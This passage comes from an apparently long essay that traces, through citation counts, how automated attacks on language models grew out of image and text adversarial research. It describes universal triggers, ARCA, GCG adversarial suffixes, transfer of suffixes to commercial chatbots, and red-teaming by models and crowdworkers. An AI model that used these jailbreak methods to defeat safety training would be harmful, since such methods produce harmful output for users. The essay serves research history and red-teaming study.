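They then used the same search on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a given text. They optimised the trigger to make about thirty hand-written racist statements more likely. Of 100 samples that followed the trigger, 63 contained explicit racism, and the trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. This was an automated search for a string that makes a language model produce harmful text, four years before the adversarial suffixes of Zou and colleagues. It was not a jailbreak, because GPT-2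 had no safety training to defeat.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) cites HotFlip, Behjati's paper and the work on universal image perturbations. Because simple checks can detect nonsensical triggers, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) takes up the problem of finding triggers that read like natural language, which Wallace and colleagues had left open.

### A search for knowledge, then for failures

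*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the trigger search to find out what language models had learned, rather than to attack them. Researchers usually tested this with handwritten fill-in-the-blank questions, but a model may fail such a question because of its wording even when it has learned the answer. Shin and colleagues, who included Wallace and his co-author Sameer Singh, instead added trigger tokens to every question and used the search to change them so that the correct answers became more likely.

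AutoPrompt's scoring rule drops a term from HotFlip's estimate. All the candidates for one position replace the same old word, so the dropped term, *e*_old·∇*L*, is the same for each and doesn't affect their ranking. In the toy example, the scores become 2 and −0.5 instead of 1.5 and −1.0, in the same order. AutoPrompt follows the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, since its purpose is to improve the model's answers. After scoring the candidates, Shin and colleagues ran the model on each of the top *k* and kept the best. With the resulting prompts, the language model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt written by hand.

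Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, turned the search back towards failures. Jones and his three co-authors, at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, wanted to find surprising behaviour before a model's release, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt *x* and an output *o* together:

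maximise φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*)

The function φ scores how well the pair shows the target behaviour, *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces the output after the prompt, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

ARCA changes one token at a time. Jones and colleagues credit Ebrahimi and Wallace for the two-stage procedure of ranking all tokens with a quick estimate and computing the exact objective only for the best. But the estimate is inaccurate for output tokens, because the gradient includes the effect of a change on how likely the later tokens are but leaves out how likely the new token itself is after the earlier ones. For the last output token, the gradient of the probability term is zero. Jones and colleagues compute the missing part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. For the rest, they average the gradients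 at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the current one, because a linear estimate becomes less accurate farther from the token where the gradient is taken.

ARCA consistently found more examples of the target behaviours than AutoPrompt did. Some of its prompts also transferred to a much larger model. Jones and colleagues took 100 short prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, which produced toxic text for 20% of them.

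### Is the chain of citations unbroken?

The counts below come from the May 2018 text of HotFlip, the revised preprint of AutoPrompt, the conference version of Behjati's paper and preprints of the other three. The middle column gives the source each group credits for its method of choosing replacement words.

| Paper | Source credited for the word search | Image-domain robustness references |
|---|---|---|
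| Papernot and colleagues (2016) | Image attacks | 6 of 25 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017) | None | 5 of 18 |
| Behjati and colleagues (2019) | None explicitly | 6 of 27 |
| Wallace and colleagues (2019) | HotFlip | 4 of 37 |
| Shin and colleagues (2020) | Universal triggers | 0 of 31 |
| Jones and colleagues (2023) | HotFlip and universal triggers | 3 of 60 |

Some classifications are doubtful. Counting two general works on the security of machine learning in Papernot's list could raise its total to eight. Ebrahimi's total could rise to six with a paper on "natural" adversarial examples, counted here as text work. Wallace's total of four includes another doubtful case, the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues.

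The idea of a universal attack can be traced through citations to image research. In AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues for a search that finds one set of tokens for many inputs, and Wallace and colleagues credit the image work for universality. AutoPrompt's reference list includes neither image robustness papers nor HotFlip, so someone who read only that list would think the method came entirely from research on language.

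The citations for the word search go back no further than HotFlip. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite five image papers but credit neither these nor any other source for the estimate. One of the five, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced the fast gradient sign method, but Ebrahimi and colleagues cite it for adversarial training, a defence they applied to their own classifier. This still counts as a method citation, so a coder who didn't check its purpose would trace an unbroken chain from ARCA to the image attacks, which the papers don't support.

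ARCA also does without universality, since Jones and colleagues look for individual pairs of prompts and outputs. They took the ranking procedure from Wallace, who had taken it from HotFlip. They cite Szegedy and Goodfellow directly, but only to describe adversarial attacks in general and explain how auditing differs. The method citations therefore trace ARCA's search back only to text research in 2017.

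### Could text researchers have found it alone?

Ebrahimi and colleagues probably could have found HotFlip's estimate on their own. It is a first-order Taylor approximation, which any mathematically trained researcher would know. For a linear spam filter it is exact, because swapping one word for another changes the score by the difference between their weights. Daniel Lowd, a co-author of HotFlip, had studied attacks on such filters in 2005, and HotFlip's related-work section traces the field back to that research. Biggio and colleagues also suggested a rule for keyword counts in their 2013 paper that was close to HotFlip's scoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite neither that paper nor the 2016 one by Papernot and colleagues, so they may well have worked out the estimate themselves.

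Jones and colleagues mention another line of research, which uses gradients to sample from discrete distributions and faces similar difficulties. The earliest paper they list from it is from 2021, which is too late to show that anyone reached the estimate independently of HotFlip. The research still suggests that people with quite different goals find gradients useful for discrete choices.

The objection is less convincing as an account of what happened. The spam studies were more than a decade old when Papernot and colleagues adapted image attacks to a neural text classifier, and HotFlip came a year later. Ebrahimi and colleagues took both their definition of an adversarial example and their method of adversarial training from the image literature. When their defended model still failed against a stronger attack, they compared the result with findings in computer vision. They may not have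 needed image research to derive the estimate, but that research had made attacking neural networks through their inputs a well-known problem, and they presented HotFlip as work on that problem.

The objection mostly fails for universality. Wallace and colleagues name the image work as the source of the idea, and Behjati's paper shared two authors with that work. Text researchers did have some precedents. Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages in 2017, and Ribeiro and colleagues published rewriting rules in 2018 that could each change a model's answers on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues cite both, and text researchers might eventually have got from rewriting rules to universal triggers without the image work.

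## Which earlier work do the adversarial suffix papers cite?

By early 2023, researchers could search automatically for strings that made a language model produce harmful text, but they had tried this mainly on models without safety training. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a safety-trained model in June 2023, and it mostly failed. A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues got a similar search to work by adding an adversarial suffix to each request (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023).

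Carlini and colleagues took every method they credit from robustness research, while Zou and colleagues took all of theirs from research on language models. Both reference lists contain slightly more image-domain robustness work than text adversarial work, and neither contains a paper devoted to red-teaming.

Three later papers show what earlier work researchers cited once the suffix attack was well known. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapted an image attack to text. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of that attack with an older optimisation method. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) searched for fluent prompts instead of nonsense strings.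 These three papers are not in the sample of twenty. The counts below also exclude AutoDAN and the 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, two suffix papers that are in the sample.

The counts come from the December 2023 text of Zou's paper and from preprints of the other four. The last column splits the method citations into image work, text work and everything else.

| Paper | References | Image robustness | Text adversarial | Alignment training | Alignment red-teaming | Method citations (image / text / other) |
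|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2023) | 55 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Zou and colleagues (2023) | 49 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 / 4 / 0 |
| Geisler and colleagues (2024) | 31 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 / 4 |
| Biswas and colleagues (2025) | 51 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Lian and colleagues (2025) | 69 | 10 | 29 | 4 | 1 | 0 / 2 / 0 |

Work on text makes up 13% of Carlini's references and about 40% of those in each of the three later papers. Much of the increase comes from the literature on attacking chatbots, which hardly existed in June 2023.

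HarmBench, a benchmark for automated red-teaming that appears in all three later lists, is the hardest paper to classify. It counts here as text adversarial work because it mainly compares attacks on language models. Another reader could call it alignment red-teaming because people at the Center for AI Safety, an alignment organisation, helped to write it. That would add one to each list's red-teaming count. A 2024 paper by Wichers and colleagues on red-teaming with gradients, in Geisler's list, is similarly hard to classify. Even if both papers changed category, Geisler's list would have only three red-teaming papers out of 31.

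### An image attack that worked and text attacks that didn't

Carlini and colleagues wanted to "unify these two research directions", the alignment of language models and the study of adversarial examples. They asked whether a model trained to be harmless stays harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input.

They first tested text attacks, running two existing ones against three models and counting an attempt as a success if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The attacks were ARCA, the search by Jones and colleagues, and GBDA, which Guo and colleagues had published in 2021. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot tuned to avoid toxic output. GBDA never succeeded more than 1% of the time on Vicuna.

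The attacks may have failed because Vicuna is robust or because they were too weak to find inputs that would break it. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, a model nearly always continues with "Obama", but a few preceding texts make it close a bracket instead. They found such rare continuations on GPT-2 by brute force, then tested whether each attack could find a text that produced them. ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA passed only 30.6%. The failed attacks on Vicuna were therefore little evidence that it was safe.

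Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Such a model converts a picture into the same kind of numbers it uses for words, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the model's output back to the pixels. They used projected gradient descent, citing Mądry's paper for it, and allowed "arbitrarily large" changes to the picture. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tested.

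All three of their method citations are to robustness research. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the image attack. For the tests with known solutions, they cite Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) for a framework for checking whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence, and Lucas and colleagues (2023) for a way of constructing test cases. The citations of ARCA and GBDA are material citations because these attacks were being tested. A coder who treated running an attack as using its procedure would count five method citations, three of them to robustness research.

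In one sentence, Carlini and colleagues cite Russell, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Ngo, and Carlsmith as alignment researchers who think advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential risk, and they cite Bostrom for the idea of existential risk itself. They add that if those researchers are right, an attack that makes such a model misbehave even once would be devastating. The paper cites these five works to explain why its question matters, but its experiments use nothing from them.

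In the list, "Ganguli et al., 2022" is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which Carlini and colleagues cite for the complex behaviour of large models. Anyone counting red-teaming papers could easily mistake it for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which shares many of its authors. The only public jailbreak source is a Reddit post about a role-playing prompt, which Carlini and colleagues cite to explain how their own attacks differ.

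Other doubtful cases in this list are a paper on disguising malware, counted as "other", and one on prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read), counted as text work. Reclassifying either paper would change a column's count by one and would not affect the method citations.

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better text attack might make aligned models produce harmful output. They reasoned that the image attack had already shown that harmful inputs exist, at least among the numbers a model computes from a picture, and that the known text attacks were too weak to rule out harmful strings of words. So when Zou's team began, they had strong reason from image research to expect success, but that research had not produced a search method that worked on words.

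### What Zou and colleagues credit

The 49 references in Zou's paper divide as follows.

| Category | References | Share | Method citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-domain robustness work | 14 | 29% | 0 |
| Text adversarial work | 13 | 27% | 4 |
| Alignment training work | 8 | 16% | 0 |
| Alignment-community red-teaming | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Public jailbreak sources | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Other: attacks on speech recognition | 3 | 6% | 0 |
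| Other: models, datasets and the rest | 11 | 22% | 0 |

Six of these classifications are debatable. The papers by Wei and by Carlini count as text work because both attack language models. Limiting that category to automated attacks on text alone would leave 11 text references and raise the last row to 13. Two papers on tuning prompts and on constrained text generation are under "other" but could count as automated prompt search. A theoretical paper on the limits of alignment counts as alignment training work, and a dataset of ethical judgements counts as "other", though one could swap them. None of these changes would affect the image total, where the only doubtful case is again the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues.

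Image and text research are almost tied by share of references. The method citations decisively break the tie, because Zou and colleagues say that each part of their attack already existed in very similar form and that their contribution was to combine the parts carefully.

Zou and colleagues credit the idea behind their attack's objective to Wei and colleagues and to Carlini and colleagues. They look for a suffix that makes the model begin by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started to agree usually carries on. Requiring one exact harmful answer would be too strict, because a model could comply in many different ways. Carlini's team had found that fixing only the first token of the answer was often enough in attacks through images. In text, this risks producing a suffix that replaces the request with a harmless one, so Zou and colleagues changed the target to also repeat what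 the user asked for.

They also mention that the approach had "received some amount of attention" among people who write jailbreaks by hand, but they cite no forum post or website for this. Members of the public may therefore have contributed part of the objective without being cited.

The other part is the search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou and colleagues describe it as "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method" and say that HotFlip and AutoPrompt use the same gradient to score replacement tokens. AutoPrompt tests candidates only at one position chosen in advance, while GCG draws candidates from every position and keeps the one that helps most. Both methods run the model the same number of times per step.

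Zou and colleagues compared several search methods, including AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ (a 2023 method by Wen and colleagues). They gave each method 100 harmful strings and counted how often it made the model output a string exactly. In a separate test, they optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

| Search | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B | New requests, Vicuna-7B | New requests, Llama-2-7B |
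|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

In 2023, at least, the approach from text research worked much better than the one from image research. GBDA and PEZ, the methods that failed, are the closest to image attacks. Both apply ordinary gradient descent to continuous numbers that stand in for words. The two methods that worked score a list of real tokens and then test the best ones, as HotFlip's successors do.

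The table also shows that AutoPrompt, an older search, matched GCG on new requests to Vicuna when it used Zou's objective. In tests by Carlini's team, ARCA, a more refined search than AutoPrompt, had succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better objective accounted for much of the progress. Zou and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for why nobody had done this sooner, which is that text researchers had mostly tried to fool classifiers, where the hard part is keeping the meaning of the text intact. Fooling a classifier with a meaningless string proves little, so they had no reason to look for one.

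All 14 image citations are framing citations. Zou and colleagues use them to introduce adversarial examples, explain theories of why attacks transfer, and warn about defences. They point out that most defences for image classifiers are too slow or reduce accuracy too much for practical use, and that filters for detecting adversarial images have all failed. They expect language models could follow the same pattern. The image literature matters to the paper's argument as a precedent for what might happen next, but not to its algorithm.

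The best objection to a score of zero is that "universal" and "transferable", both in the paper's title, are terms from image research, and the paper's most striking result is a suffix with both properties. Zou and colleagues cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for universal perturbations, and Szegedy's and Papernot's work for transfer. If working on many inputs and working on other models count as objectives that Zou and colleagues adopted, these three citations become method citations, and image work's share rises from 0 of 4 to 3 of 7.

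The stricter code seems right, because the citations appear only in a survey of related work. Zou and colleagues cite nobody when they explain how they optimise one suffix over many requests. They still got the idea of universality indirectly from image work, through AutoPrompt and Wallace's triggers, but the word search again goes back only to HotFlip.

Zou and colleagues cite no red-teaming papers, but they knew the practice and the term, since they say that one of their two test sets "resembles a red-teaming exercise". They cite seven papers on training models to follow human preferences, all as examples of the safety training they set out to defeat.

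### An image precedent missing from the list

Zou and colleagues made their suffixes transfer to other models by optimising against several models at once. They cite no source for this step, although image researchers had been doing the same for years.

The precedent is Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They wanted to make an unfamiliar model give a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any mistake. With images made against a single network, this almost never worked. Across five well-known networks, at most 4% of the images produced the chosen label on a network other than the one they were made for. Liu and colleagues guessed that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another, so they looked for an image *x* that solves

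minimise −log(Σᵢ *αᵢJᵢ*(*x*)) + *λd*(*x*, *x*₀)

Here *Jᵢ*(*x*) is the probability that model *i* gives to the chosen label, the weights *αᵢ* add up to 1, and the last term penalises distance from the original image *x*₀. They optimised the images against four networks and tested them on the fifth, which gave the chosen label for between 11% and 46% of the images, depending on which network was held out. They also tested images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model they had never seen. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 18% of the images made against four networks and 2% of those made against one.

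Zou and colleagues did much the same with language models, optimising suffixes against small open models and then trying them on commercial chatbots. Their formula differs slightly because they add up the models' losses, whereas Liu and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If two models give the target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both gave 0.5. With added losses, the uneven pair has a higher loss (2.4 compared with 1.4), and the search gains more by raising the lower probability. In practice, Liu and colleagues computed an update for each network and summed the updates, which brings the two procedures closer.

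Optimising on more models seems to have mattered. The best suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on two Vicuna models succeeded on 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, an early Anthropic chatbot. A suffix optimised on those models and two others succeeded on 37.6%. Success also rose from 34.3% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5, but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Each side of the comparison used only one or two suffixes, so some of these differences could be luck.

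They very likely knew the precedent, although they could have arrived at the idea on their own, since they were already adding up losses over many requests and adding them up over many models is a small step. Five of the 14 image papers they cite have a member of their own team as an author, and the idea was common in that field. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives Liu's attack its own section. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) credits Liu and builds on the approach. By March 2023, the abstract of *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) called attacking several models "an effective strategy" without naming anyone. The likeliest explanation for the missing citation is therefore that the technique had become too familiar to need a source, which Merton called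 obliteration by incorporation.

The coding rules don't count missing citations, so image work accounts for none of Zou and colleagues' four method citations. If they had cited Liu for this step, image work would have had 1 of 5 method citations, but its share of all references would have risen by only about one percentage point, from 14 of 49 to 15 of 50. The omission therefore hardly affects the overall share, which already includes many ornamental citations, but it greatly affects the share meant to show where the method came from. Zou's four method citations are good evidence that the search came from text research, but poor evidence that nothing came from image research.

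None of the other four papers cites Liu either, but Liu's work is less relevant to them. Biswas and colleagues, for instance, leave transfer between models to future work.

### The image attack arrives late

In February 2024, after GCG, Geisler and colleagues showed that projected gradient descent, an image attack and "the default choice for generating adversarial perturbations in other domains", could also work on text.

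Geisler and colleagues let each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens during the search. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a position might start as 60% of the first, 30% of the second and 10% of the third, or (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose a gradient step changes this to (0.9, 0.3, −0.2). One share is now negative, so a projection replaces the result with the nearest valid mixture, (0.8, 0.2, 0), which removes the third token. Mądry's image attack also uses a projection after each step, to keep the changes to a picture within a set limit. Geisler and colleagues added a second projection that pushes each mixture towards a few tokens, and at the end they choose the token with the largest weight at each position.

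On Vicuna, this method succeeded on 87% of requests within a minute of computing per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. GBDA also relaxes words into continuous numbers, so the poor results of 2023 must have been due partly to how GBDA did the relaxation, and not to a difference between pixels and words that no method could overcome.

This is the only one of the five suffix papers that credits an image attack for its search over text. Only one of its six method citations is to image work, though. Another is to Zou and colleagues for the jailbreaking objective, and the other four are to general mathematics and optimisation, such as a 2008 algorithm for the projection and a 1988 statistical physics paper for a measure of how spread out a mixture is.

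Geisler and colleagues note that researchers had already applied projected gradient descent to graphs (networks of connected items), "utilizing similar continuous relaxations". They cite four papers on graphs and combinatorial problems, and Geisler is an author of three. An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so an attacker faces the same difficulty as with words. The team probably took the relaxation from its own work on graphs, but they mention those papers only as earlier applications, so the citations count as framing.

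Biswas and colleagues keep the mixtures but remove the projection. They multiply each weight by a positive factor instead of adding the gradient, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the factors in the example are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.9, 0.3, 0.05), which rescales to (0.72, 0.24, 0.04). No weight can turn negative, so the projection isn't needed. They credit the update to a 1997 paper by Kivinen and Warmuth on linear prediction, and the way they stabilise it to a 2022 paper on choosing investment portfolios.

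Biswas and colleagues' method citations include Geisler and colleagues, who cite Mądry. Biswas and colleagues borrowed the mixture of tokens but discarded the projection, which is the part that came from the image attack. The trace has to follow the mixture of tokens, because following citations alone would connect this attack to image research in two steps, through a component it doesn't use.

Lian and colleagues' paper is the clearest example of one that cites work on image attacks without using its methods. A whole subsection describes attacks on vision models, with formulas for the fast gradient sign method, two iterative versions and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their own attack uses none of these. It builds a prompt one token at a time, keeps only continuations that the model itself finds probable, and checks whether the answer has the intended meaning. They don't credit anyone for this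 search, and both method citations in the main text are for evaluation procedures. Their formula for projected gradient descent adds new random noise at every step, whereas Mądry and colleagues randomise only the starting point. This is probably a slip, of a kind people make when they describe a method without using it.

Both alignment red-teaming citations in the table are to Perez and colleagues. Lian and colleagues use prompts generated by Perez and colleagues' methods as baselines, so their citation is material. Geisler and colleagues cite the work only as background.

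By 2025, credit for ideas from image research had also begun to shift to work on language models. Biswas and colleagues cite Szegedy and Goodfellow for the existence of adversarial examples, but they cite only Zou's paper for transfer and universality, and don't cite Moosavi-Dezfooli. A follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), appeared later that year. A reader tracing "universal" and "transferable" back through Biswas's references would reach Zou's 2023 paper on chatbots, and would have to read its related-work section to learn that the terms came from image research.

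## Which earlier work do the red-teaming papers cite?

Red-teaming papers cite research on image attacks almost as rarely as papers on adversarial suffixes cite red-teaming research. Four prominent red-teaming papers contain 22 citations for the methods they use to find and judge failures. Of these, one is to image-domain robustness work, four are to text adversarial work and seven are to alignment research. None of the seven alignment citations is to an earlier red-teaming paper, and five are to work on training models from human preferences, whose techniques the red-teaming researchers reused to look for failures.

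*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) uses one language model to write test questions for another. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes attacks on chatbots by people paid to carry them out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) trains a classifier on inputs that had fooled it. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao et al., 2023) introduces PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites a jailbreak until it works.

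The counts come from the February 2022 version of Perez's paper, the November 2022 versions of Ganguli's and Ziegler's, and the July 2024 version of Chao's. Ziegler's paper is not in the sample of twenty. The counts exclude two red-teaming papers that are in the sample, Casper's and Mehrotra's.

| Paper | References | Image robustness | Text adversarial | Alignment training | Alignment red-teaming | Method citations (image / text / alignment / other) |
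|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | 93 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 2 / 6 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 61 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 55 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 / 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Chao and colleagues | 55 | 12 | 23 | 4 | 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 1 |

The last column leaves out general tools such as optimisers, diversity measures, survey forms and tests of defences, because nearly every paper cites some and they are not very informative about red-teaming. The column's alignment figure includes both alignment categories, plus two web posts by alignment researchers that fit neither.

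Several of the other codes are debatable. Test suites and templates for probing text models count as "other", and moving them to text work would add six to Perez's text count, four to Ganguli's and one each to Ziegler's and Chao's. Papers on extracting private training data could also count as text work. A review of attacks on images, graphs and text counts as image work in two of the lists, and a 2011 paper on the security of machine learning counts as "other" in Ziegler's. Ganguli's list would have a third red-teaming reference if OpenAI's account of testing DALL·E 2, an image generator, counted as red teaming. Chao's text count includes five papers on defending language models. None of these changes would affect the method citations.

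### A language model that writes the questions

Perez and colleagues wanted to find a chatbot's harmful replies before its users did. They open with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets in 2016. Microsoft had prepared for abuse of the system and still missed that attack. People who write tests by hand will always miss some, so Perez and colleagues automated the job in three steps:

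1. A language model writes a test question *x*.
2. The chatbot under test gives a reply *y*.
3. A classifier estimates the probability *r*(*x*, *y*) that the reply is offensive.

The chatbot was a version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. In the simplest method, called zero-shot generation because the model sees no examples, the team gave Gopher only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It produced 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

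To raise the rate, the team put successful questions into the prompt as examples, or trained the model further on them. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each output and gradually shifts towards outputs that earn more. The reward for a question was

−log(1 − *r*)

A reply that the classifier thinks is 50% likely to be offensive earns 0.7, and one at 99% earns 4.6. If this were the whole objective, the model could find one question that works and repeat it forever. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

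minimise (1 − *α*)·*L* + *α*·KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

Here *L* is the reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the expected reward rises. The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities, *p*, have moved from those of the starting model, *p*₀. Suppose the starting model would write "invisible" 1% of the time at some point in a sentence. Raising this to 2% gives a divergence of only about 0.004, while raising it to 50% gives about 1.6, or 400 times as much. A larger *α* penalizes such changes more.

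The next table shows how much the setting mattered. Similarity measures how much of a question's wording also appears in other questions from the same source.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Successful questions as examples | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Further training on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
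| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

Lowering *α* from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot tends to give an offensive answer when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. These questions are fine for measuring how often one attack works, but not much better than a single question for finding out what is wrong with the chatbot.

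### Where the parts came from

Perez and colleagues don't credit anyone for the three-step arrangement, which they contrast with earlier work in which people wrote the tests or checked the replies. They name sources for most of the components. The GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues inspired them to put examples in the prompt. They took their text-sampling method from a paper by Holtzman and colleagues, and their reinforcement-learning algorithm from one by Mnih and colleagues. They cite four papers for the drift penalty, including *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and others.

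The 2019 paper belongs to the research that led to today's RLHF, where the penalty keeps a model from drifting into odd text that merely exploits its reward. Perez and colleagues kept the penalty but rewarded the model for making another model misbehave. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised their research, also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Attack papers usually cite alignment training work as their target, but Perez and colleagues used it as part of their attack method.

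The four sources don't support calling the penalty an alignment invention. The earliest is a 2017 paper by Jaques and colleagues on fine-tuning sequence-generation models, and another, from 2018, is about reinforcement learning in general. The other two count as alignment training work, though one of them, a later paper by Jaques on learning people's implicit preferences in dialogue, is a doubtful case. The list also omits the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Ganguli's and Ziegler's papers both cite.

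Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset, which Jing Xu and colleagues published at a natural language processing conference in 2021. It contains conversations in which paid workers tried to get chatbots to say offensive things. Perez and colleagues also used its questions as the human benchmark in the table above, turned 20 of them into templates for testing bias against different groups, and drew examples from 85 of its worst conversations when generating longer dialogues.

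The citation of BAD is coded as a material citation because BAD is a dataset, but it is more important than that code suggests. The reinforcement learning maximises the classifier's offensiveness score, and the classifier was trained on BAD. If the citation were recoded as a method citation, text work would have one of the nine in Perez's list, and image work would still have none.

### Image attacks as context and warning

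Perez and colleagues cite the standard papers on adversarial examples in image models. They describe their approach as related to adversarial examples and cite Szegedy for the idea. When they discuss how outsiders might misuse automated red-teaming, they warn that keeping a commercial chatbot's details secret offers only limited protection, because attacks often transfer between models. They cite Szegedy again for this, along with Liu's work on attacking several image models at once and two papers by Papernot on training a substitute for the target. They cite Goodfellow as an example of using gradients to guide an attack, which a company's own red team could do because it has full access to the model.

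These are all framing citations, though the ones on transfer are more than decoration, since they support a specific argument about risk. (Anyone repeating the count should also watch for a second Goodfellow paper in the list. It introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of training two networks against each other, and isn't about adversarial examples.)

Perez and colleagues avoided gradient search partly because they wanted tests that resembled what real users might type. They describe the output of earlier searches, including Wallace's universal triggers, as arbitrary or unintelligible. A nonsense string shows that a model can fail but gives a developer little idea of what to fix. The readable questions were more useful. When the team grouped the questions that made the chatbot fail, they found that it often went along with questions that assumed something unpleasant. They also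 traced one recurring offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data. Unlike gradient search, their method needed no access to the chatbot's internals.

The reinforcement-learning version of red-teaming resembles an adversarial attack only in a general way. It searches for inputs that maximise a score for bad behaviour, just as Biggio's attack on PDF detectors searched for inputs that minimised a score for maliciousness, but a similarity this broad would also cover most software testing. The procedure does not depend on a perturbation, a budget or a gradient with respect to the input. The paper does encourage others to develop red-teaming with full access to the model, especially to produce more realistic adversarial examples, so it treats the two lines of work as compatible.

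Ganguli and colleagues dismiss learned adversarial examples in almost the same terms. They cite Szegedy, say that such examples "often seem arbitrary and unintelligible to humans", and call them a different kind of attack from their own. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent papers, because Ethan Perez was an author of both and helped frame the second.

### People paid to attack chatbots

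Ganguli's team used people instead of a model, recruiting 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and try to get it to say something harmful. At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the workers two chances to catch a bad reply, and the team could use their choices to train a model to score harmlessness.

The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

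- a plain language model
- a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that generated 16 replies and offered only the two that scored as least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Prompting made little difference. Choosing the least harmful of 16 replies gave the best protection at most sizes, though Ganguli and colleagues suspected those models were harmless mainly because they were evasive. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the attacks were less varied than one would expect from the total. The reviewers who later judged a sample agreed only modestly on which attacks had succeeded.

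Ganguli and colleagues name the BAD study and the paper on Google's LaMDA chatbot as the closest work to theirs outside Anthropic. In both, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot in open-ended conversation, and researchers used the results to make it safer. Like the BAD researchers, Ganguli's team gave workers a short list of possible topics and didn't otherwise restrict them. The Anthropic study was mostly a larger version of BAD, which had about 5,000 conversations with three chatbots of up to 2.7 billion parameters, but it also tested newer safety training. The Anthropic study's other three method citations are to work on alignment training, for the comparisons, the scoring model and the training of the chatbots.

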